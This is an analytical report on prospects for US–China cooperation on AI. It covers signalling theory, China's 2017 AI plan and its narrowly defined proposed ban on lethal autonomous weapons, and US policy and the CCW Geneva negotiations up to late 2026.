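# Prospects for AI cooperation between the United States and China: autonomous weapons, alignment research and governance bodies

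## What cooperation means here, and what China signalled in 2017 and 2018

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each sees the other as its chief rival. But since 2016 their governments, companies and scientists have proposed working together on limits to AI in weapons, research into making AI systems safe, and shared standards of good practice. How far this cooperation can go depends on what each side has offered and whether the other has reason to believe it. China's offers need the closest reading, because in 2017 its government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI and, in the same document, called for international cooperation on the rules.

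### Forms of cooperation

The weakest form of cooperation is the parallel statement, in which each government declares something similar in its own words and neither signs anything. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) printed both versions, which differ. There may well be an agreement behind them, but an outsider cannot tell what it covers.

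The next form of cooperation is dialogue, in which the two sides regularly explain their views but have no duty to act on what they hear. Diplomats sort such talks by who takes part. In Track 1 governments talk to each other, in Track 2 private experts do, and in Track 1.5 officials join the experts. Officials can commit their governments but must follow instructions, while private experts can speak more freely but cannot commit their governments. Official talks can also go wrong when the two sides send different kinds of people. Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the two governments' May 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

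Incident notification requires a little more cooperation. Each side warns the other when something goes seriously wrong, as the two governments agreed in September 2026 to do through a special channel. The next level is shared research, in which scientists from both countries work on the same problem and exchange results. The most important field here is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to detect when they do not. The level above that is membership of a common body, in which both sides accept the same procedures and meet year after year.

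Binding rules are the strongest form of cooperation and the hardest to get. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, where a Group of Governmental Experts drafts the texts. The CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state objects. By April 2018, the United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom had all rejected a ban, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018), and any one of them could have blocked it.

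The order is only rough. A treaty with a loose enough definition can bind its parties less than a well-run joint laboratory does.

### Signals, commitments and four questions

A signal is a statement or act by which a government or firm shows that it is willing to cooperate. But a government that plans to cheat also has good reason to sound friendly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) explains that people cannot credibly reveal their private intentions when others know that they gain by bluffing. The best-known solution is what political scientists call a costly signal, which burdens the sender so heavily that an insincere party would probably not send it.

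The idea goes back to the Cold War. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that a state makes its word credible by making it impossible, or ruinously expensive, to go back on. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, separated two ways of paying. Leaders can tie their hands, so that their own public punishes them later if they do not follow through, or they can sink costs at once, for example by mobilising troops. Quek added two more, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI:

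| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public policy statement, or a vote in a multilateral body |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to recover the cost | Licensing rules for algorithms, or large test facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, for as long as the promise lasts | Continued verification, or accounting for the AI chips in data centres |
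| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can offset the cost | Investment in AI models that people can interpret |

Most of what governments have exchanged on AI belongs in the first row, where a signal is only as strong as the audience that would punish a broken promise. In Fearon's account, that audience is domestic. China's leaders face no competitive national election, so the punishment would have to come largely from abroad. American leaders may not face much more punishment at home. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain by it.

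Patell and Guest also describe two ways in which even an honest signal can become unreliable. In what they call the power shift problem, a promise made when a country is weak may not hold once AI has made it strong, because the gains from breaking it have grown. The type shift problem arises because leaders change, and the same leaders change their minds. Their worry is about America after a sudden leap in power, but the first problem also fits China in 2017, when its government admitted in print that it lagged in basic theory and high-end chips. Trump supplied the American counterpart in September 2026, when he told reporters that a country in the lead does not open up its AI to the other side, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

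Patell and Guest define a commitment as a pledge to do, or not to do, something in the future, and call it credible if adversaries believe the state will keep it. To be useful, a commitment must also be specific enough that people can tell whether someone has broken it. "We support the safe development of AI" is too vague to meet that standard, so it is at best a signal.

Four questions apply to any offer: what the party making it gave up, how specific it was, whether the other side answered it, and whether anyone can check that the party kept to it. The answers affect one another. Under the consensus rule, for instance, a state gives up almost nothing by proposing a ban that it expects others to veto, and if they do veto it, the proposer's sincerity remains untested.

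### One word for safety and security

Much of what China has offered depends on how one translates the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. Engineers who write in English usually use "safety" when a system might harm the people around it and "security" when attackers might harm the system, so the translator has to choose. In DigiChina's English version of China's 2017 AI plan, *Full Translation* (2017), the government wants AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" in one passage and "secure and controllable" in another, although the Chinese word is *anquan* in both.

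*Anquan* also covers politics. China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media and official language, examined standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025 in the name of AI *anquan*. Chatbot developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly, and guard against 31 kinds of risk. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, top the list. A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write a set of sample questions that treats talk of Taiwan's democratisation as a violation. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety in December 2024 helped develop the standards.

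China Media Project offers this as a warning to Western researchers who see Chinese and American ideas of AI safety converging. One researcher it names is Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who argues that the Chinese term has begun to include the extreme risks that worry scientists elsewhere. The two readings are compatible, because a list that begins with political content can also include other dangers, and China Media Project itself acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international standards. But if two governments endorse "AI safety" together without naming the dangers they mean, they have agreed on very little.

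### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It is mainly a plan to catch up with other countries and then overtake them. The government called AI a new focus of international competition and conceded that China trailed developed countries in original theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and talent. By 2020 China was to draw level with the world's advanced countries, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it was to lead in some technologies, with an industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with an industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

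The plan discusses cooperation in two later passages. In the part on laws and ethics, the State Council pledged that China would take an active part in global AI governance, study problems common to all countries, and deepen international cooperation on AI laws, regulations and rules. It gave two examples of common problems, "robot alienation and safety supervision". The plan does not define robot alienation, but the phrase probably refers to machines that escape or turn against human purposes. If so, it is the closest the document comes to the concerns of alignment research.

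The other passage, on resources, is more practical and commercial. In it, the government encouraged Chinese AI firms to work with leading foreign universities and research teams, buy or invest in companies abroad, and open research centres there. It also invited foreign firms to open research centres in China. It wanted joint research centres as part of the Belt and Road, its programme of investment and infrastructure abroad, and favoured new international AI organisations and jointly written standards.

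The plan's commitments on cooperation are much vaguer than its industrial targets. Readers can check whether the core industry passed 150 billion yuan by 2020, but not whether China has "deepened" cooperation on AI law, because the plan gives no date, partner, budget or responsible ministry for it. China also gave up nothing by making these commitments. Still, they carry some weight because the plan was an instruction to China's own administration, and a government has less reason to posture there than at a diplomatic conference. Kania, who is otherwise sceptical of Chinese motives, found China's part in the weapons talks consistent with the plan.

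The plan also contains the best American argument for caution. A separate section calls for military-civilian integration in AI, with regular channels between universities, companies and military units, and for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. An American laboratory that accepted the invitation to do joint research would have had to consider that its results might reach the Chinese military, because the State Council had set out both aims in the same document.

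### Xi's message to the Shanghai conference

On 17 September 2018 Xi sent a letter to the opening of the first World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Li Qiang, then the city's Party secretary and later China's premier, read it out. *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018), published by Shanghai's industry commission (SHEITC), records that seven state bodies sponsored the event, including the ministries of science and of industry and the internet regulator. More than 200 AI companies took part.

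Xi asked other countries to deepen cooperation and to discuss together the new problems AI raises in law, *anquan*, employment, ethics and governance. In return, according to Xinhua's *China willing to share opportunities in digital economy* (2018), he offered to promote development jointly, protect *anquan* jointly and share the results, and he named technology exchange, data sharing and markets for applications as areas for cooperation. These are the interests of a trading country with a great deal of data and a large market. Only the promise about *anquan* bears on risk, and the word could be translated as faithfully by "safety" as by "security". Both official English versions chose "security". China Daily's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018) prints the Chinese phrase, 共护安全, next to "safeguard security", and the Shanghai commission's version uses "keep security".

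The letter does poorly on the four questions. Xi risked little by sending it, and he proposed no date, institution or first step. He addressed every country at once, so no particular government had to reply, and the letter contained nothing that could be checked. It does show that by 2018 China's head of state was willing to endorse international cooperation on AI before an audience from nearly 40 countries, and he has kept doing so. In July 2026 he attended the conference in person for the first time. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that he again said developing and governing AI should be a global effort. He was somewhat more specific this time, announcing plans to work with several international bodies. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) presents his message as a vision meant to challenge American dominance, though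 it could also reflect a sincere wish for common rules.

### Three offers in a trade war

Xi's letter came during a trade war in which technology was a central grievance. The Trump administration was accusing Beijing of stealing American companies' secrets, while China kept out some of the American firms its own companies hoped to work with, as CNN's *Silicon Valley is working with China to ease fears about AI* reported. The dispute continued into late 2026, when the two governments were relying on a trade truce that runs to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

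In April 2018 China's delegation in Geneva called for a ban on the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The State Council supported joint research centres and the study of common safety problems, which left room for joint research on alignment, but there was no programme for it. In October 2018 Baidu, which runs China's biggest search engine, became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a body that large American technology firms had set up to agree on good practice.

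The main dates, up to December 2026:

- 2016: Facebook, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM found the Partnership on AI.
- December 2016: China supports a legally binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons in a paper for the CCW talks.
- 20 July 2017: The State Council issues its AI development plan.
- 13 April 2018: China's delegation in Geneva calls for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons.
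- 17 September 2018: Xi's letter opens the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- October 2018: Baidu joins the Partnership on AI.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva to discuss AI.
- May 2026: Trump visits China, and the two leaders agree that their governments will hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.
- 23–25 September 2026: During Xi's state visit to Washington the two sides agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).
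- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, with a fourth expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

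## The weapons China proposed to ban

China has explained its proposal on autonomous weapons in more detail than its other two offers. Since 2016 its diplomats have sent several papers to the CCW and added to them in speeches. These documents describe a ban that would cover a very small class of weapons and let every country keep developing them. The proposal has also become less definite over time. In April 2018 China said it wanted to negotiate a treaty. By October 2025 it supported doing so "when the conditions are mature".

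### From a protocol to a ban, 2016 to 2018

China set out its case against autonomous weapons in December 2016, in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016). The law of war requires soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to call off attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. China doubted that autonomous weapons could make the distinction and said they could not judge proportion. It expected difficulty holding anyone responsible for what the weapons did. It also warned that developing and using them would make war cheaper, and so easier to start.

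China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, similar to the CCW's existing protocol on blinding lasers, and asked states to be cautious in the meantime. Governments that oppose a ban often say they already do legal checks on new weapons before fielding them. China wanted a protocol because these checks differ from country to country and, in its view, bind nobody.

In the same paper, China wrote that states first had to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, a reservation that has shaped its position ever since. They needed to settle how autonomy differs from automation and remote control, and exactly what part people must play. China rejected "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners for a ban prefer, as too vague. This is a fair complaint, but it meant that China's support for a treaty depended on a definition that nobody had yet written.

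China described the weapons it had in mind in a position paper for the April 2018 meeting in Geneva. Kania noticed that the paper no longer supported a binding protocol. It called only for full consideration of general legal norms, and warned against any prejudged outcome that might hold back AI technology. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wished to negotiate and conclude a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. One way to reconcile the paper with the announcement is that China would sign a treaty if it covered only the weapons described in the paper.

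The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, asked the delegation what it meant. In a statement to the meeting that day, published by Human Rights Watch, the campaign reported the delegation's answer that the ban was "limited to use only". Wareham (2018), the campaign's coordinator, added in *Report on Activities* that China did not support a ban on development or production. The campaign still included China, with an asterisk, on its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew to 26 that week.

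The asterisk showed that China wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, but not that China also defined them differently, which matters at least as much. The campaign defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that identified, selected and attacked targets without meaningful human control. China's definition covered far fewer weapons, so the 26 countries on the list were not all asking for the same ban.

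### The five characteristics

The fullest version of China's definition is in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). There it proposed to sort autonomous weapons into an "unacceptable" class, which states should prohibit, and an "acceptable" class, which they should regulate. It gave the unacceptable weapon five basic characteristics, which it had already listed in 2018 in nearly the same words:

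- **Lethality:** the weapon has a sufficient lethal charge and the means to deliver it.
- **Autonomy:** there is an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody has any way to end the operation.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it will kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
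- **Evolution:** by interacting with its surroundings it can learn on its own, and expand its functions and abilities beyond what people expect.

China proposed a treaty against weapons with all five characteristics, but worded the proposal tentatively, writing that the international community "could consider" following the example of the blinding-laser protocol. It also wrote that the characteristics should not be "limited to" these five. If states took that as permission to add a sixth condition, the treaty would cover even fewer weapons.

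In the same paper, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but is always under human control. People can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the legal rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. Each government would decide for itself how to regulate such weapons.

Applying the five characteristics to particular weapons shows the effect most clearly. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The ship's gun in the table automatically tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, because a crew would react too slowly.

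| Weapon | Lethal? | No human intervention? | Impossible to stop? | Kills regardless of target? | Learns beyond expectation? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loitering munition with a recall link | Yes | No, if an operator supervises it | No | No | No | Outside the ban; probably acceptable |
| Drone swarm with an abort command | Yes | Yes, unless an operator steps in | No | Depends on its targeting software | Possibly | Outside the ban; acceptable only if people keep control throughout |
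| Ship's automatic defence gun | Yes | Yes, in automatic mode | No | No | No | Outside the ban; probably acceptable |
| Landmine | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it can disarm itself | Yes | No | Outside the ban, but not acceptable |
| Learning system with no off switch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on its targeting software | Yes | Inside the ban if it kills regardless of target; otherwise in neither class |

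Only the last weapon could fall under the ban, and only if it attacks whatever it meets. An engineer could put it outside the ban by adding an off switch. Kania similarly observed in 2018 that a weapon with a failsafe for shutting it down, or with even slight human involvement, would not meet China's description. The 2022 paper also leaves open whether states should judge a weapon by its design or by what happens in battle. If an enemy jams a loitering munition's recall link, the weapon becomes impossible to stop, at least temporarily, even though its designers never intended that.

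Landmines can be used to test the definition's logic, though nobody expects it to regulate them, since they have their own CCW protocol and China distinguishes automatic from autonomous weapons. A landmine has four of the five characteristics. Nobody would call it acceptable, because the soldiers who laid it cannot suspend it and it does not distinguish soldiers from farmers. But it is not unacceptable under the definition either, because it does not learn.

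This gap between the two classes is large. Every weapon in question is lethal, and each of the other four characteristics may be present or absent, which gives 16 possible combinations. Only the combination with all four present is unacceptable. An acceptable weapon must be under human control, possible to stop and able to respect the law on targets, which rules out three of the four characteristics. That leaves two combinations, or only one if a weapon that learns beyond human expectation cannot be "reliable and manageable", as China also requires. The remaining 13 or 14 combinations belong to neither class. Some describe weapons that no one would build, so the count doesn't show how many real weapons are affected. But the gap includes weapons that armies might well want, such as one that chooses military targets competently and cannot be called back.

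China did not explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither category. A government that wanted to field one could correctly argue that the weapon lacked one of the five characteristics, while a critic could correctly argue that it failed the test for acceptable weapons.

The law of war already forbids weapons that by their nature cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. A weapon that kills regardless of conditions and targets is therefore illegal today, whether or not it can learn or be switched off. A treaty on China's terms would restate that rule for a special case, so it would prohibit very little that armies may now lawfully do. It might still be worth having, because a specific ban is harder to argue around than a general principle.

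Chinese delegates who discussed the definition with researchers did not think it was narrow. They expected technology to soon make weapons without any human oversight possible, above all in advanced countries such as the United States, and a ban is easiest to agree on before anyone has the weapon. China also argued in 2022 that broadening the discussion would bring out more disagreements and make any result harder to reach, which is true under a consensus rule. But China's definition is so narrow that states might accept it because agreeing to it would require almost nothing of them.

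### A ban on use only

Arms treaties differ in how many stages of a weapon's life they cover, from development to use. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is among the broadest. Its members promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have.

The 1995 blinding-laser protocol, which China named as its model in both 2016 and 2022, is much narrower. It prohibits countries from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not from developing, producing or storing them.

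| Act | Chemical Weapons Convention | Blinding-laser protocol | China's 2018 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Develop | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Produce | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Stockpile | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Transfer | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, if "use only" is literal |
| Use | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Taken literally, China's 2018 offer was therefore narrower than the laser protocol China used as its model, which also bans exports. Perhaps nobody asked the delegation about exports and China would have accepted the same ban.

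A ban on use alone still lets a country keep the forbidden weapon ready. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession, and in the following decades several powers built up large stocks to deter rivals who might break the ban. If the United States had accepted China's 2018 proposal, it would have been in the same position, with no right to object to Chinese development and a strong reason to continue its own. Autonomy makes this worse because the difference between a lawful and an unlawful weapon may be a line of software, and it is unclear how anyone could check.

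One argument for the distinction is that a ban on development would be hard to write without also restricting civilian work. The software that lets a delivery drone recognise a house is similar to the software that lets a military drone recognise a tank. China worried in 2022 that general prohibitions might undermine countries' right to use the technology peacefully, and other governments share that worry. In Geneva in March 2026, India asked for a passage protecting peaceful uses of autonomy, and Turkey proposed one on civilian and dual-use technology.

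China has also raised concerns about development. It warned of its effects in 2016, urged countries in 2022 to "enhance self-restraint on research and development activities", and repeated the appeal for restraint in developing AI weapons in October 2025. These are requests, though, and a government can follow them for years without anyone being able to identify what it has chosen not to develop.

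By then a stricter rule looked out of reach in any case. On 3 September 2026 the chair of the Geneva group dropped a paragraph that the Austrian delegate said had dealt with manufacturing. According to the United Nations transcript, he dropped it because some delegations could not accept the word "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and the milder "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the loss.

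### What China has said since 2021

In December 2021 China submitted a paper to the CCW on regulating military uses of AI. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* criticized the paper for not restricting machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. The paper may indeed lack such a restriction, but it covered military AI as a whole, and China returned to autonomous weapons seven months later.

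In 2018, China used the five characteristics to define lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon that lacked any of them would have been left out of the discussion. In 2022, it used them to define only the weapons that states should prohibit, and added that its two classes would not hinder further talks on the definition. The change was a small but real concession, because China accepted that some autonomous weapons without all five characteristics need rules, though it left those rules to each country.

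The paper also gives China's military argument for autonomy, which is that it reduces a weapon's dependence on people and outside support and helps the weapon adapt and survive on the battlefield. China also wrote that military uses of AI should help to reduce casualties among soldiers, protect civilians and prevent unintended escalation. In 2016 it had said that an autonomous weapon could not make proportionate decisions. The two positions are consistent if a person makes the legal judgement and the machine carries it out, but China's emphasis had changed considerably in six years.

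After that, China put less emphasis on a ban. At the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025, it said it supported negotiating a binding instrument when conditions were mature. States should first agree on a working description of the weapons and on what the rules would cover, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). China did not say who would decide whether conditions were mature, or by what test.

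A month later, in its *Working paper* (2025) for the annual CCW meeting, China discussed autonomous weapons in a single paragraph, about as much space as it gave to its help with clearing landmines. It called the CCW the most appropriate forum and supported continuing the talks to make substantive progress as soon as possible. It did not mention a ban, and it neither mentioned nor withdrew the five characteristics.

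China made its most specific recent statement in Geneva on 2 March 2026. It is recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), so the wording may be slightly off. The group was working on a description of autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The Chinese delegate raised four points.

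China wanted all three functions in the description, but each added condition removes weapons from the category. The Swiss delegate warned that "identify" could exclude most, if not all, of the systems under discussion, since a person usually specifies in advance what a weapon's targets look like. Ireland, Brazil and Austria had similar worries.

To satisfy them, the chair had added a sentence under which a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. China found this vague. Its delegate asked whether setting the parameters by which a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets is human intervention. If it is, the delegate argued, the weapon should not count as autonomous. China wanted the sentence clarified or deleted.

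Whether a person or the machine decides what to attack is central to the dispute. Suppose an operator loads images of a type of tank into a loitering munition and launches it, and an hour later it finds and destroys such a tank. On one view, the operator decided what to attack and the munition searched for it. On the other, the operator chose only a type of target, and the munition decided that this particular object was a target at that moment, with those people nearby. Most of the legal difficulty China itself identified in 2016 lies in that last decision, because the operator could not know who would be near the tank.

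China also insisted that lethality was an intrinsic property of the weapons, and asked the group to return to the May 2025 wording on that point. It wanted to exclude long-established conventional weapons from the category, with a definition that was neither so narrow that it created loopholes nor so broad that it blocked lawful new technology. The US delegate, by contrast, had said earlier that morning that the category included weapons already in use for decades, such as ships' defence guns and loitering munitions.

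India also had doubts about the sentence on parameters, fearing that it would cover guided missiles whose target a person had already fixed, and Israel preferred to delete it. By 31 August the draft had changed. According to the United Nations transcript, the Italian delegate read out a version in which a system was not autonomous if the people planning or carrying out an attack determined "the specific target or specific group of targets". France understood the draft to cover a weapon that identified targets itself, even if a person had set their characteristics beforehand. On that reading, the munition hunting for a type of tank is autonomous, but a missile that someone has aimed at one particular tank is not.

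The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, so China did not object. China accepted a shared text that describes autonomous weapons as ones an army might actually own, rather than as machines with five improbable characteristics. This is probably the most important change in the Chinese position since 2018. But accepting this description did not commit China to a ban, and the group's mandate left open whether the text would ever become a treaty.

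In the following week, diplomats prepared for the treaty's Review Conference in November. The Austrian delegate said that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing and asked for a mandate to negotiate. China welcomed the report and hoped that the conference would agree on a "mutually acceptable mandate", according to the United Nations transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. That phrase could mean either a mandate to negotiate or several more years of discussion.

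### Is the ambiguity deliberate?

Kania was suspicious of the 2018 proposal from the start. She pointed out that on the day China's diplomats called for a ban, its air force released details of a contest to test fully autonomous drone swarms. A 2011 entry in the Chinese military's dictionary described an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. That description covers far more weapons than the diplomats' five characteristics do, and Kania concluded that the diplomats and the military might not have the same thing in mind.

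Kania also drew on Chinese military doctrine, in which "legal warfare" means using law to restrict an opponent and make its conduct look illegitimate. If China's leaders approached the CCW this way, they could side with the countries that want a ban, stay free to build autonomous weapons, and leave the United States to explain its refusal to a public that cares more about the issue. She called the result strategic ambiguity. She cited cyberspace as a precedent, since Beijing had denounced American "hegemonism" there while building up its own offensive forces.

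The timing of the drone contest is the most striking evidence in this case but perhaps the weakest, because the air force's contest was a form of development, which China had just confirmed it was not offering to stop. The cyber precedent is stronger evidence because it concerns what China did, but Kania also cites research by the political scientist Iain Johnston, who found that China after Mao sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrained it. Doctrine is evidence of how Chinese officers think about law in general, but it does little to explain why a delegation made a particular proposal.

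China's later conduct fits part of Kania's reading. A government that mainly wanted to embarrass Washington would have kept repeating its call for a ban, but by 2025 China was barely mentioning it, so a propaganda campaign is unlikely. China's conduct is consistent with a wish to keep its options open, because a country that says it will support a treaty once conditions are mature can avoid ever signing one without having to oppose it.

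A more charitable explanation is that China sincerely wants to agree on a definition first. In 2016 it called agreement on a definition the precondition for everything else, and in 2025 it again asked for a definition first. This consistency over nine years suggests a settled view more than a manoeuvre. The view may still be self-interested, because a government that wants to avoid a treaty can insist on a perfect definition indefinitely.

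The best argument for believing the offer comes from Kania herself. She thought the Chinese military was unlikely to release fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield, partly because the technology was brittle and partly because the military values central control and hesitates to give its own officers much independence, let alone machines. It is also the armed wing of the Communist Party, with a duty to protect the Party's rule. She recalled a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when a user asked whether it loved the Party. Commanders who find that answer intolerable from a chatbot will not want a drone that learns beyond their expectations and ignores orders to stop.

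If this is right, China would probably keep a promise not to use the weapons it described, because its generals already distrust them. But giving them up would therefore be no sacrifice, so the offer reveals little about China's intentions.

The preference for control may also weaken in war, because a drone that must wait for permission is useless once an enemy jams its radio link. Turkey's delegate made this argument in Geneva in August 2026, when she asked for wording that would let weapons keep enough autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves under electronic attack. Kania had already noticed that Chinese officers objected less than others to having a person supervise a weapon without approving each shot, though jamming would prevent that supervision too.

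### Chinese programmes

According to Kania, China's military was working in 2018 on AI for drone swarms, for analysing and countering enemy signals in electronic warfare, and for helping commanders make decisions. She expected the work to continue with little transparency.

The Chinese papers on autonomous weapons from 2016, 2022 and 2025 do not name any Chinese weapons, so the most public evidence in 2025 was what the armed forces chose to display. At the parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, they showed uncrewed combat aircraft, armed ground robots and large underwater vehicles. The parade established that China has at least prototypes of the machines on which autonomous weapons would be built.

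The parade displays do not show how the machines choose their targets. A drone steered by a distant pilot looks the same as one that finds its own targets, and the same aircraft may do either, depending on the software its crew loads. A parade therefore cannot settle whether China already has weapons that fit the 2026 Geneva text's description, which covers those that identify, select and engage targets without intervention. The five characteristics are narrower. None of the weapons on display need have had all of them, and an air force has little reason to buy an aircraft it cannot recall.

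## The American position and the Geneva negotiations

The United States has never supported a treaty against autonomous weapons. Its armed forces may develop and use them under an internal order that dates from 2012, and its diplomats argue that the order and the existing law of war are enough. China supports a treaty in principle, but in Geneva the two countries have often wanted the same things. Both prefer the CCW to any other forum, and both insisted that the talks cover only "lethal" weapons.

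### American policy in its own words

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

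Judgement is different from control. A commander who studies an area, finds only enemy tanks there and launches a loitering munition has exercised judgement, even if nobody can watch or recall the munition afterwards. Control, as most governments in Geneva use the word, also means limiting the weapon while it operates and being able to stop it. The word "appropriate" makes the American standard more flexible still. American diplomats explained in 2018 that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation, which is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs less human attention per shot than a drone hunting vehicles near a town. But it is very hard to show that anyone has broken such a rule.

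The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised guns that defend ships and bases, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in an urgent military need. The directive forbids no weapon outright, and the department can rewrite it at any time, so other governments cannot rely on it as a promise.

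In 2018 the United States rejected new law and argued that autonomy could make war less cruel. In a paper for the Geneva talks that year, American diplomats described munitions that deactivate themselves if they find no target, so that they leave no live explosives for civilians to step on. Software might detect civilians whom soldiers had missed, or estimate damage more accurately. A machine guarding a position could also wait before shooting, because no soldier's life would depend on firing first. These benefits are plausible, but a treaty could permit all of them and still forbid weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

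By 2023 the Biden administration wanted international standards, but only non-binding ones. In February it published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which it revised that November. Governments that endorse it commit to conducting legal reviews of weapons, having senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, testing systems throughout their life cycles, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 governments endorsed it, but China did not. A year earlier, China had listed "impossibility of termination" as one characteristic of an unacceptable weapon, so both governments had stated in writing that people should be able to stop these systems.

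The Trump administration has been warier of the word "control". At the Geneva session of March 2026, the American delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations objected that this was too weak. Good faith depends on intent, so a commander who sincerely expected a weapon to hit only tanks would meet the standard even if the weapon then hit a bus.

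Varella, who monitors the talks for a women's peace organisation, connects the proposal with a dispute in Washington a few weeks earlier. The AI company Anthropic forbids customers to use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to change its terms and designated it a "supply chain risk" when it refused. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The contract reportedly bars OpenAI's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But Directive 3000.09 refers to human judgement rather than human control, so the clause's strength depends largely on how the department interprets its own rules.

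### How the Geneva group works

In 2023 the CCW's members gave the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group cannot make law. Diplomats chose the word "instrument" because it can mean either a treaty or a voluntary code, so governments that disagreed about the goal could start drafting together.

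The group met for ten days a year, in two sessions, from 2024 to 2026 under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch. In 2024 he combined the governments' proposals into a single draft, the "rolling text", and revised it after each round of comments. Between sessions he held informal consultations, some of them closed to campaigners. China helped pay for ten delegates to attend, and at the last session the chair thanked it along with Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Slovenia (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

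The rolling text included a caveat that no part of it had consensus until all of it did, so a government could accept a paragraph for two years and still object to it on the final night. This favours the government most willing to leave without a result, and the others have to guess which one that is.

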